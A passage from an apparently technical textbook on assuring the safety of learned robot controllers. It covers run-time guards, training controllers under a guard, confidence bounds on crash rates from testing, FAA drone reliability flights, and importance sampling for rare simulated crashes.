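In the earlier wall example, with α = 1 per second, a robot moving at 8 m/s and 12 m from the wall had to brake at 2 m/s² or more. If the network commands 1 m/s² of acceleration, the filter replaces it with 2 m/s² of braking. If the network already brakes at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. A simplex guard would leave the network in control until the robot was just over 8 m from the wall, then brake fully. The filter starts earlier and brakes more gently, and a larger α makes it step in later.

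The barrier condition assumes continuous time, but the filter updates its command only at intervals. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that continuous-time guarantees don't automatically extend to sampled or delayed commands. The designer therefore needs a margin large enough to cover whatever can happen before the next update.

#### Checking a certificate during operation

A barrier certificate may be too large to verify over the whole state space. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check only the states the machine could soon reach. At each observation, their monitor encloses the possible future states, using limits on the commands but no knowledge of the network. If the enclosure touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate near the boundary between them. It triggers a fail-safe response if the certificate doesn't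 hold there.

For a monitor that observes the machine every ε seconds, each check must finish within ε and look ahead by at least

2ε + h

where h is the time the fail-safe response needs. The extra 2ε covers the time until the following check has finished. A delivery robot that needs 2.5 s to stop and observes its speed every 0.1 s must look ahead 2.7 s.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite with six states. An attempt to verify in advance a certificate with eight layers of 16 units had not finished within two hours. The monitor looked up to 20 s ahead and took less than 16 ms per step on average, within the satellite's 0.1 s control interval. But the guarantee holds only if every check finishes in time, and an average doesn't show that.

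The results also depended on how far ahead the monitor looked. For a certificate already known to be invalid, it raised alarms in 5 of 323 runs with a 4 s lookahead and in 181 with a 20 s lookahead. A longer lookahead covers more of the states where the certificate is wrong, including many that the satellite wouldn't have entered.

### Training with a guard

Engineers can also use a guard during training to keep a real robot from damaging itself while it learns. The network may then rely on the guard, because without a penalty for interventions, training does little to discourage commands that the guard will correct.

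Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers to measure this, using two learning algorithms and several kinds of guard. The table covers controllers trained with one of the algorithms and a simplex guard that simulates its backup, and shows how often they completed their task with the guard on and off.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with guard | Success without guard |
|---|---|---|---|
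| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence was common in two-dimensional docking and absent for the pendulum. It also varied between controllers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't always prevent it.

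Success rates can hide the problem, because a spacecraft can dock after speeding for most of the approach. Two-dimensional controllers trained with an explicit simplex guard and no penalty succeeded in 85% of runs with the guard on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke a safety limit in about 155 of 230 steps, compared with about one step per run for controllers trained with the penalty. Training that treated the guard's corrections as the network's own commands never produced a successful docking with this guard.

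Training without a guard and penalising violations was the most effective approach overall. Where a machine must stay safe during training, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a guard and penalising the controller whenever the guard intervenes. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that a guard removed after training no longer enforces safety, so the engineer has to verify the unguarded controller separately.

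### How guards fail

A guard's proof assumes the robot can brake at a certain rate. Suppose a wet road halves the robot's braking to 2 m/s², while its guard still assumes 4 m/s². At 8 m/s, the guard starts braking when the wall is 8 m away, but the robot needs 16 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 5.7 m/s. Designing the guard for weaker braking prevents this, but makes the robot slower on dry days.

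The guard can also act on a wrong state. If the speedometer can read up to 0.3 m/s too low, the guard must add 0.3 m/s to every reading, which lowers the acceleration cap by 3 m/s². With the wind allowance, the robot must then stop accelerating at a reading of 9.65 m/s. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes more general methods that allow for estimation errors, and notes that better estimates permit less cautious filtering.

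An error allowance doesn't help if the sensor fails completely. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a guard can fail at the same moment as the planner if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map. A shared power supply is also a risk, because low voltage can cause errors in otherwise separate computers. Giving a speed guard its own wheel sensor and power supply may therefore improve safety more than a better algorithm would.

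Conflicting limits can leave the guard without any permitted command. A robot crossing a road might have one rule against stopping on the roadway and another against approaching a pedestrian ahead, and it may be unable to obey both. The optimisation problem in a barrier-function filter then has no solution. *Physical AI* lists a fallback for this case among the basic requirements for a filter. The designer can rank the rules, or keep the robot off the road until it has room to cross.

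Even with a correct rule, intervention can come too late. At 10 m/s, a machine travels 2 m during a 0.2 s delay in sensing and switching. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their fail-safe response may come too late if the machine is already close to leaving the certified region. Their checks can also take longest near the edge of that region, because the monitor has to examine more pieces of the certificate.

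Backup actions can themselves be dangerous. Full braking protects a car from an obstacle ahead but can cause a rear-end collision on a motorway, and a drone can't safely switch off its motors in flight. The proof has to cover the backup in all the conditions where it might take over. It also has to cover the return from the backup to the network, since a guard that hands back control too early may switch back and forth between the two.

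Arora and colleagues argue that guards such as filters and monitors need too much computing power for small spacecraft, so they rely on training instead. Without a guard, the satellite still broke some of its limits after training. The delivery robot's cap needs only a few arithmetic operations, so the objection about computing power applies mainly to guards that solve an optimisation problem or simulate a backup.

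Once the machine is in service, engineers should record how often the guard intervenes. A rising rate can mean that the brakes are wearing out or that the network is meeting unfamiliar conditions. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns against raising the alarm threshold just to reduce interventions, because this can hide declining safety.

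## How many tests a crash-rate bound needs

Proofs and guards deal with the hazards an engineer has modelled. Tests of the real machine also include crashes from causes nobody modelled, such as a loose connector or a child behind a parked van. But tests only produce a crash rate, and it takes a great many runs to establish that the rate is low.

### The bound after a clean record

Suppose the delivery robot crashes with the same probability p on every run, and no run affects another. The probability that it completes n runs without a crash is then (1 - p)ⁿ. For a robot that crashes on 1% of runs, this is 37% for 100 runs, 13% for 200 and just under 5% for 299. A tester who planned 299 runs and saw no crash can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below 1%, because a robot with a rate of 1% or more would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without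 a crash.

Setting (1 - p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the general formula:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 - p)

Since ln(0.05) is about -3 and ln(1 - p) is close to -p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, n runs without a crash support a bound of about 3/n. For example, each of Corsi and colleagues' policies completed 100 trials without a collision, which supported a bound no tighter than 3%, well above the rates at which the policies later collided.

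A test that allows no crashes can also reject good robots. A robot that crashes on 0.1% of runs, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of crashing at least once in 299 runs.

### The bound after one or more crashes

For k crashes in n runs, the tester adds up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k crashes. The upper confidence bound is the p at which the total equals 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 - p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k

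C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs end in a crash. With k = 0, the formula reduces to (1 - p)ⁿ. A tester who decides in advance to allow one crash needs 473 runs for the 1% claim instead of 299, but the robot with a 0.1% crash rate then passes 92% of the time instead of 74%.

Rates per hour or per mile call for the Poisson formula, which has no separate runs to count. If m is the number of crashes to expect during the test (the rate multiplied by the hours), the bound comes from

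Σ e⁻ᵐ mⁱ ÷ i! = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k

The solution is m = 3.00 for no crashes, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 16.96 for ten. Dividing m by the hours tested gives the highest rate consistent with the result. This bound is 4.7 times the observed rate after one crash and 1.7 times the observed rate after ten.

| Claim at 95% confidence | No crashes | One crash allowed | Two crashes allowed |
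|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of runs | 29 runs | 46 runs | 61 runs |
| Below 1% of runs | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |
| Below 0.1% of runs | 2,995 runs | 4,742 runs | 6,294 runs |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 47 million hours | 63 million hours |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3.0 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours | 6.3 billion hours |

The fourth row corresponds to the EU's indicative criterion for deaths involving fully automated vehicles. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years without a death to meet it.

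### Deaths on the road

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied these formulas to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

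That figure assumes the fleet causes no deaths. If it kills people at about the same rate as human drivers, estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. The fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

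Bounding the rate of less serious events takes far less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support a claim of doing no worse. Kalra and Paddock also note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to 64 million. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass half the time.

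Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes estimates that billions of miles are needed. Those estimates rely on a normal (bell-curve) approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Using exact limits for zero to ten fatal crashes, Young finds that a fleet could show it is safer than human drivers with only millions of miles in California, the US or China. In Sweden, where driving is much safer, it would need 1.9 billion miles.

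The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which doesn't use that approximation. Young's method, called mid-P, counts only half the probability of the observed result. When no events are observed, this lowers m from 3.0 to 2.3, or 211 million miles at the US fatality rate, but the chance of a wrong claim can then exceed 5%. Most of the gap between millions and billions of miles comes from the choice of claim, because showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers can take much less driving than measuring its death rate precisely.

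### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

Two 1993 papers had already reached a similar conclusion about flight software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

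One failure is too few to judge a system reliably. If the tester wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a system that meets the target, and about a 1% chance of accepting one that is ten times worse, the tester must wait for three failures. That takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies of the system.

Butler and Finelli also examined three possible shortcuts:

- Engineers could extrapolate from the falling failure rate as they remove bugs. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that mattered would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend had continued perfectly.
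- Several teams could write the same program independently, so that a vote among the versions masks any one mistake. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 such versions processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would have.
- Testers could run the software faster than real time. This would work for a system that receives one input a day and needs 0.1 s to process it, which would take 1.3 years to test. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second and leaves little time to gain.

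Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit with Bayesian inference, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t hours without failure should expect it to survive another t hours with probability

t ÷ (t + t) = 1/2

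A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing. An observer with stronger prior beliefs needs less testing, but those beliefs need a basis. If all ten products of a development method have been reliable enough, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one will be too, which is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

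Neither argument makes the target unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The arguments apply to learned controllers as much as to conventional software, because both fail through design mistakes, not wear. Testing is still practical when the target is modest, such as one failure in 1,000 runs.

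### Tests that can stop early

A plan for 299 runs ignores what the early runs reveal. Abraham Wald developed a test during the Second World War, the sequential probability ratio test, that lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. Suppose a robot that crashes on 0.1% of runs counts as good and one that crashes on 1% counts as bad. The tester keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each run by

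- 0.999 ÷ 0.99 = 1.0091 if the robot didn't crash;
- 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1 if it did.

Each factor is the probability of that result for a good robot divided by its probability for a bad one. The tester accepts the robot when the score reaches 20 and rejects it when the score falls to 0.05.

If a robot's crash rate is 1% or more, its score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it. The same reasoning limits the chance of rejecting a good robot to 5%.

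A robot that doesn't crash passes after 332 runs, slightly more than the 299 of the fixed plan. One crash raises the total to 587. The test saves the most runs on bad robots, because two crashes within the first 179 runs end it. A robot that crashes on one run in ten would on average crash for the second time at run 20. But the tester has to choose the two crash rates before starting, and the runs must still be independent.

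Robotics researchers also use sequential tests to compare two policies, often in tens of trials. One method runs policies A and B from the same starting positions and ignores every pair of runs in which both succeed or both fail. If the policies are equally good, each remaining pair is as likely to favour A as B. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.8 when only A succeeds and by 0.2 when only B does, and declares A better if the score reaches 20, which happens if A wins the first six of these pairs.

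If A succeeds on 90% of trials and B on 50%, independently of each other, this takes about 18 pairs on average. The number is small because both policies fail often and the difference between them is large. If A crashed on 0.1% of runs and B on 0.2%, nearly every pair would be a tie, and the tester would need more than 17,000 pairs even with the best choice of multipliers. A comparison in tens of trials can therefore help a designer choose between prototypes, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the winner's crash rate is low enough.

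### Counting evidence from before the test

Before the first road test, an engineer who has verified a run-time guard already has some reason to expect few crashes. An ordinary confidence bound does not use that evidence. Bayesian inference can include it, but needs a complete probability distribution over possible crash rates. When a test produces few crashes or none, the resulting bound depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, and engineers rarely have evidence for its details.

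*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two prior beliefs about the crash rate, then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the road figures above. In its example, an engineer is 90% confident before any road test that the car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The goal is 95% confidence that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate.

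In the least favourable distribution, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the human rate, where a dangerous car is hardest to recognise. The test then has to separate two possibilities:

- a good car, with 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile and a probability of 90%;
- a bad car, with 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and a probability of 10%.

The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the good car and have to reach 19 to 1, which is the same as 95%. A good car is more likely than a bad one to drive n miles without a death, by a factor of e raised to n times the difference between the two rates. This gives

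9 × e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × n) = 19

n = ln(19/9) ÷ (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) = 69 million miles

That is a quarter of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The same formula shows how much of the saving depends on the engineer's starting confidence:

| Confidence before the test | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

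At 50%, the result is almost the same as without any prior evidence, but at 95% the engineer has already assumed what the tests were meant to show.

With 90% starting confidence, a single death raises the method's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the ordinary bound requires 435 million after one death. The increase is this large because Zhao and colleagues allow the good car's rate to be as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so in the least favourable case the death is strong evidence that the car is the bad one.

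The result therefore depends on whether the 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to justify such confidence at the levels now wanted for cars.

The method looks more practical for modest targets. For example, an inspection robot on an offshore rig might be required to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. If an engineer is already 90% confident that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000, the robot would need about 830 clean runs instead of 2,995.

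### The FAA's flight tests for small drones

The FAA certifies some small drones largely on the evidence of flights without failures, a process it calls *durability and reliability* testing. Only drones that can do limited harm qualify. According to ASTM (2020), a standards body, the drone must be electric, fly no higher than 400 feet and stay away from open-air crowds. Its kinetic energy is also limited, and one pilot may supervise at most 20 aircraft.

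Matternet's M2 delivery drone was the first non-military drone to receive an FAA type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design. The evaluation took four years, according to AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*. Military & Aerospace Electronics described the durability and reliability flights as one of the final steps.

The FAA's criteria for another delivery drone, Wing's 15-pound Hummingbird, appear in the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024). The applicant has to fly the drone in every phase of flight, up to all its operating limits, and with as many aircraft per pilot as it will have in service. During these flights, no failure may cause

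- a loss of flight, such as a collision;
- a loss of control;
- a departure from the permitted area;
- an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, objected to the last condition. It didn't want every landing after a detected fault to count as a failure, since landing somewhere safe is arguably the right response. The FAA agreed to exempt only landings at sites it had accepted in advance, because these flights measure how often the system fails and separate tests examine what happens when it does. The strict definition also makes the test more informative, because failures of all kinds are more common than crashes and a bound on the failure rate also bounds the crash rate.

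The Coalition also asked that one failure not automatically restart the count if the applicant had found and fixed the cause. The FAA kept that decision. It may ask for no extra hours, some extra hours or a full restart, depending on how much redesign the fix requires.

The airline pilots' union suggested a failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA declined to prescribe a rate. It bases the amount of testing on the reliability level the applicant proposes, and settles the method in an issue paper. Flight tests could not have supported a rate as low as the union's. For example, 1,000 hours without a failure supports a bound of 3 failures per 1,000 hours, which is three million times the union's figure. A failure rate of 3 per 1,000 hours may be tolerable for a 15-pound drone over a thinly populated area, but not for an airliner.

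The flights test the complete aircraft, including any learned controller on board. But flights that deliberately test the operating limits aren't a random sample of ordinary deliveries. The calculated bound is conservative if the limits are harder than daily service, but it may be too low if daily service includes something the flights didn't cover.

### What breaks a bound

The formulas assume that each run is an independent sample of future use, that the tester follows a plan made in advance, and that the machine stays the same. A test can violate any of these assumptions and still produce a number that looks valid.

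Runs are often less independent than they appear. Suppose the delivery robot completes 300 runs without a crash, 30 on each of ten days, but whether it crashes depends entirely on the day's weather. The tester then has only ten independent samples, so the bound is 26% of days instead of 1% of runs. In a simulator with no randomness, 300 runs from the same starting state count as one test. It helps to vary the routes, days and starting states, and to count days instead of runs when the weather is the main danger.

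Unrepresentative test conditions can make the bound even less accurate. If the robot made all its test runs on dry roads and 10% of its deliveries will be in rain, the data are consistent with a crash on every wet delivery, so the true crash rate could be almost 11%. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another.

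Stopping when the results look good is harder to notice, because every calculation can be correct. Suppose a robot crashes on exactly 1% of runs, and a tester plans 299 runs to show that it does better. After one crash, the tester extends the test to 473 runs, and after two, to 628. Each plan on its own has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the robot, but together they have a 9.3% chance. With no limit on extensions, the robot would eventually pass with near certainty. A sequential test avoids this by setting a threshold that accounts for repeated looks at the results.

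Selecting the best of many controllers causes a similar error. If 250 controllers each crash on 2% of runs, about 33 will complete 100 runs without a crash by chance. A designer who picks one of the 33 has to test it again on new runs before claiming a bound.

Discarding failures also makes a controller look safer than it is. After one crash in 299 runs, the bound is 1.6%. A tester who attributes the crash to a careless pedestrian and removes it from the record gets a bound of 1%. The removal might be justified, but the tester should have defined what counts as a failure before the first run, as the FAA does.

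After any change to the software, even one that repairs the fault behind a crash, the earlier runs no longer count towards the bound because they tested a different controller. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long period without failures can rule this out. Retraining a network carries the same risk.

Zhao and colleagues describe one argument for still counting the miles driven with an earlier network. If an unchanged guard prevents most accidents, the overall crash rate might stay roughly constant when the network changes. They treat this only as a first approximation, because a new network can put the guard in situations that the old one never did.

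## Estimating rare crashes with fewer simulated runs

A delivery robot can crash in a simulator without hurting anyone, and many copies can run at once, faster than real time. But estimating the probability of a rare crash still takes an enormous number of runs if the simulator samples traffic and weather conditions as often as they occur in reality.

### The cost of plain simulation

Plain simulation, also called naive Monte Carlo, draws every condition at its natural frequency and counts the crashes. If a crash has probability p, n runs produce np crashes on average. For small p, the standard deviation of this count is about √(np), so the relative margin of error at 95% confidence is the same as for road deaths:

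1.96 × √(np) ÷ np = 1.96 ÷ √(np)

For a margin of 10%, √(np) must be 19.6, so np must be 19.6² = 384. The tester has to see about 384 crashes, which takes

n = 384/p

runs. For a one-in-a-million crash, that is 384 million.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) derives the same formula. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) mistakenly prints it with 1.96 instead of 1.96², which halves the number of runs. A tester who used that version would stop after 196 crashes, with a margin of 14%.

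The tester doesn't know p before the test and so can't calculate n in advance, but can instead run simulations until a chosen number of crashes has occurred. With 30 crashes, the margin is about 36% whatever p is. Bai and Lam warn that intervals based on the normal curve, like this one, can miss the true rate more often than they should (*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, 2023). The exact method used for real trials avoids this but gives slightly wider intervals.

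### Importance sampling

Suppose the robot crashes only in strong crosswinds, which occur on one run in 1,000. In the simplest form of importance sampling, the tester simulates a strong crosswind on every run, then multiplies the resulting crash rate by the probability of a strong crosswind. If 10% of these runs end in a crash, the estimated crash rate under normal conditions is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000.

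Each run's *weight* is the natural probability of its conditions divided by the probability with which the tester simulated them. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that crashed, divided by the total number of runs.

Now suppose gusts follow a standard normal curve, so that their strength is measured in standard deviations from the average, and the robot crashes when a gust exceeds 4.753. This happens once in a million runs. The tester moves the centre of the curve from 0 to 4.753, and half of the runs crash. A gust of strength x has the weight

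e^(-4.753x + 4.753²/2)

which is 0.0000124 at 4.753 and 0.00000036 at 5.5. If runs without a crash count as zero, the average over all runs is one in a million, the correct rate.

The number of runs for a 10% margin is 384 times the variance of a single run's result, divided by p². The mean square of the result is

e^(4.753²) × P(gust > 9.507) = 6.39 × 10⁻¹²

Dividing by p² = 10⁻¹² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 5.39. The tester therefore needs about 2,100 runs (384 × 5.39) instead of 384 million.

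### A crash region that the sampler misses

Suppose the robot also crashes in gusts from the other side, below -4.753. The true crash rate is then two in a million, but the same sampler still estimates one in a million, with a margin of 10%.

The tester can't detect the error from the results. A sampler centred on 4.753 produces a gust below -4.753 about once in 10²¹ runs, so the tester will almost certainly not see one in 2,100 runs. The method is still correct on average over infinitely many runs, because a run with such a gust would have a weight of around 10¹⁵.

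The missing region can also account for most of the crashes. If the robot crashes in gusts below -3.8 instead of -4.753, the true rate is about 73 times the estimate. Plain simulation would produce its first such crash after about 14,000 runs on average.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. As crashes become rarer, the estimate settles on the crash rate in the region the tester knows about, and the calculated error stays small. A narrow confidence interval is therefore not evidence that the search has found every way to crash.

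The table compares four ways of drawing gusts when both regions begin at 4.753.

| Gusts drawn from | Runs for a 10% margin | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| The natural curve | 192 million | 2 in a million |
| A curve centred on 4.753 | 2,100 | 1 in a million |
| Curves centred on 4.753 and -4.753, half each | 2,100 | 2 in a million |
| A curve centred on 0 and five times as wide | 9,300 | 2 in a million |

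Covering the second region takes no extra runs if the tester knows it exists. Sampling from the wide curve covers both regions without that knowledge, but takes about four and a half times as many runs. Widening fails when a simulation has many random inputs. If the tester also widens 14 inputs that have no effect on the crash, the weights vary so much that a 10% margin takes about 500 billion runs, far more than plain simulation needs. With many inputs, the sampler has to concentrate on the right conditions, so those conditions have to be found first.

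### The cross-entropy method

The ideal sampler would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every run would have the same weight, p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Building this sampler requires knowing p, but the *cross-entropy method* approaches it in steps:

1. Simulate a batch of runs and give each a danger score, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle.
2. Keep the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 10%.
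3. Adjust the sampler to fit the conditions in those runs, using the weights to correct for how they were drawn.
4. Repeat with the new sampler until the worst runs are crashes.
5. Estimate the crash rate with a fresh batch.

For the robot with a single crash region, the centre of the gust curve moves from 0 to about 1.75, 3.32, 4.80 and then 4.95 over four rounds.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to complete driving systems. In the simulator, a car drove along 2 km of an American motorway with five other vehicles, which were controlled by networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. The random inputs were the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, plus 404 weights of the driver network, which determined how the other vehicles behaved. The danger score was the shortest time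 to collision.

The search learned to box the car in and raised the speed of the vehicles behind it by 20%. The final sampler produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation for a controller that used laser measurements, and up to 18 times as many for one that also used camera images.

These figures leave out the runs used in the search. For the laser controller, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, and the final estimate took another 100,000. The rarest event in the comparison occurred about once in 80,000 runs, and the standard error of its estimated rate was 8.9 in a million. Plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had a smaller standard error, about 4.5 in a million. The search for the camera controller took only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, so the method kept an advantage over plain simulation in that case.

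For a more common event, the sampler's estimate for the laser controller was 19% below the estimate from 1.3 million plain simulation runs. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors and could be due to chance, but it could also arise if the sampler misses some kinds of dangerous traffic.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues had reported a much larger speed-up, 2,000 to 20,000 times, for crashes in which another vehicle cuts in. They described each cut-in by only three numbers: the other vehicle's speed, its distance and the time to collision. O'Kelly and colleagues had a harder problem, with about 500 random inputs.

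Sarkar and Czarnecki also studied cut-ins, but searched over types of driver. They defined eight types by how strongly a driver values distance, time to collision and fast progress. They looked for the type most likely to cause a crash, then adjusted that type's behaviour further. Their method was 33% faster than the cross-entropy method, and an engineer can see from the result what kind of driving causes crashes. But the final sampler concentrates on one type, so it can miss crashes that other types cause.

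### Multilevel splitting

Splitting, also called subset simulation, breaks a rare crash into a chain of more common events. The tester sets a series of danger levels and estimates the probability of reaching each one from the level before. For the gusts, suitable levels are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.753. Each step has a probability of 10%, so the crash rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

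After each step, the program discards the runs that didn't reach the level and replaces them with variations of those that did. To make a variation, it slightly changes a run's random inputs and keeps the change only if the new run still reaches the level. If all runs were independent, a 10% margin would take about 124,000 runs. The true number is higher because the variations resemble the runs they came from. Importance sampling with a well-placed sampler needs far fewer runs, but it requires the tester to choose a family of curves.

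The danger score determines which crashes splitting can find. If the score for a car is the distance to the vehicle in front, a run in which a lorry approaches fast from behind looks harmless, and the program discards it at the first level.

Arief and colleagues compared the methods on an artificial problem with two crash regions and crash probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one region and underestimated the probability by about 50%, although its calculated error was mostly below 5%. Splitting underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%. The cross-entropy method did well with two normal distributions, but nobody knows how many to use for a real controller.

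In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing driving systems, practitioners said they already used techniques similar to splitting in their scenario tests. They considered the large number of inputs in a realistic scenario a key limitation.

### Learned adversarial traffic

Cross-entropy and splitting mostly choose conditions for a whole run. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead trained the surrounding vehicles to create danger at particular moments.

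Most moments in traffic are uneventful, and data from them can obscure the few that matter. The training therefore removed the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones. Michigan Engineering (2023) explained that training only on safety-critical data lets a test vehicle encounter more rare events in less time. The method shortened evaluations by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

Intervening only at critical moments also limits how much the weights vary. A run's weight is the product of the weights of all its altered decisions. If altering one decision multiplies the mean square of the weights by 1.05, altering five multiplies it by 1.28, but altering 600 multiplies it by about 5 trillion, which makes the estimate useless.

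Newer work extends importance sampling to more inputs and rarer events. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) studies normally distributed inputs. It builds the sampler around the most likely failure, using the shape of the failure region near that point, and gives accuracy guarantees that hold for many inputs. If a controller can crash in several separate ways, the tester would still have to find them all.

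In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often an AI agent's own random choices lead to a rare event. They slightly change the model's weights to make the event more common, then correct the result as in ordinary importance sampling. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

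These models generate sequences of actions rather than steer vehicles, but the test design is also useful for crash estimates. Yang and colleagues had an independent reference probability for every event, so they could detect an underestimate. A tester can imitate this by making the controller worse, for instance by weakening its brakes, until plain simulation can measure the crash rate. Nobody should trust the fast method on the original controller if it gets that rate wrong, and even if it gets the rate right, it could still miss a rarer kind of crash.

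### Upper bounds when the search may be incomplete

A safety claim mainly needs an upper bound on the true crash rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops bounds that hold for a finite number of weighted runs, without assuming that their average is normally distributed.

Hoeffding's inequality is a simple way to get a formal guarantee on the estimated crash rate, but it requires an upper limit on the weights. For gusts with one crash region, a crash can't have a weight above 0.0000124, and the inequality then requires about 28,000 runs for a 10% margin instead of 2,100. With the second crash region, the weights have no upper limit because they keep growing as the gust gets stronger in the other direction. A tester who doesn't know about this region would use the old limit and attach a formal guarantee to the wrong rate.

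Arief and colleagues avoid this by counting unexplored conditions as crashes. They assume the crash region is *monotone*, meaning that if the machine crashes in one scenario, it also crashes in any scenario that is at least as extreme in every input. A single safe run then shows that all milder scenarios are safe.

Suppose the robot survives a gust of 4.5. The tester counts every stronger gust as a crash, which gives a bound of 3.4 in a million. A safe run at 4.7 lowers the bound to 1.3 in a million, close to the true rate of one in a million for that side. If the tester has tried no gusts from the other side, all of those count as crashes and the overall bound is above 50%. An incomplete search therefore makes the bound too high instead of too low.

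With two inputs, each safe run clears a rectangle between the normal conditions and the conditions of that run. Many runs clear an area with a jagged edge, and sampling around all its corners is inefficient. The complete method therefore has four steps:

1. Collect crashes and safe runs with any fast method, such as cross-entropy.
2. Train a ReLU network to separate them.
3. Shift the network's boundary until every scenario it classifies as safe lies inside the cleared area.
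4. Find the most likely scenario in each part of the remaining area, and run importance sampling around all of these points.

Steps 3 and 4 use mixed-integer programming, as some neural network verifiers do. If the network is a poor fit, the bound becomes looser but remains valid, apart from sampling error.

Arief and colleagues tested the method on a car that follows another for 60 s while the leader changes its acceleration at random every 4 s. Plain simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The method gave upper and lower bounds on the crash rate, and the network reduced the number of sampling points from 5,644 to 42. In one setting, 1,000 runs were enough to check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸.

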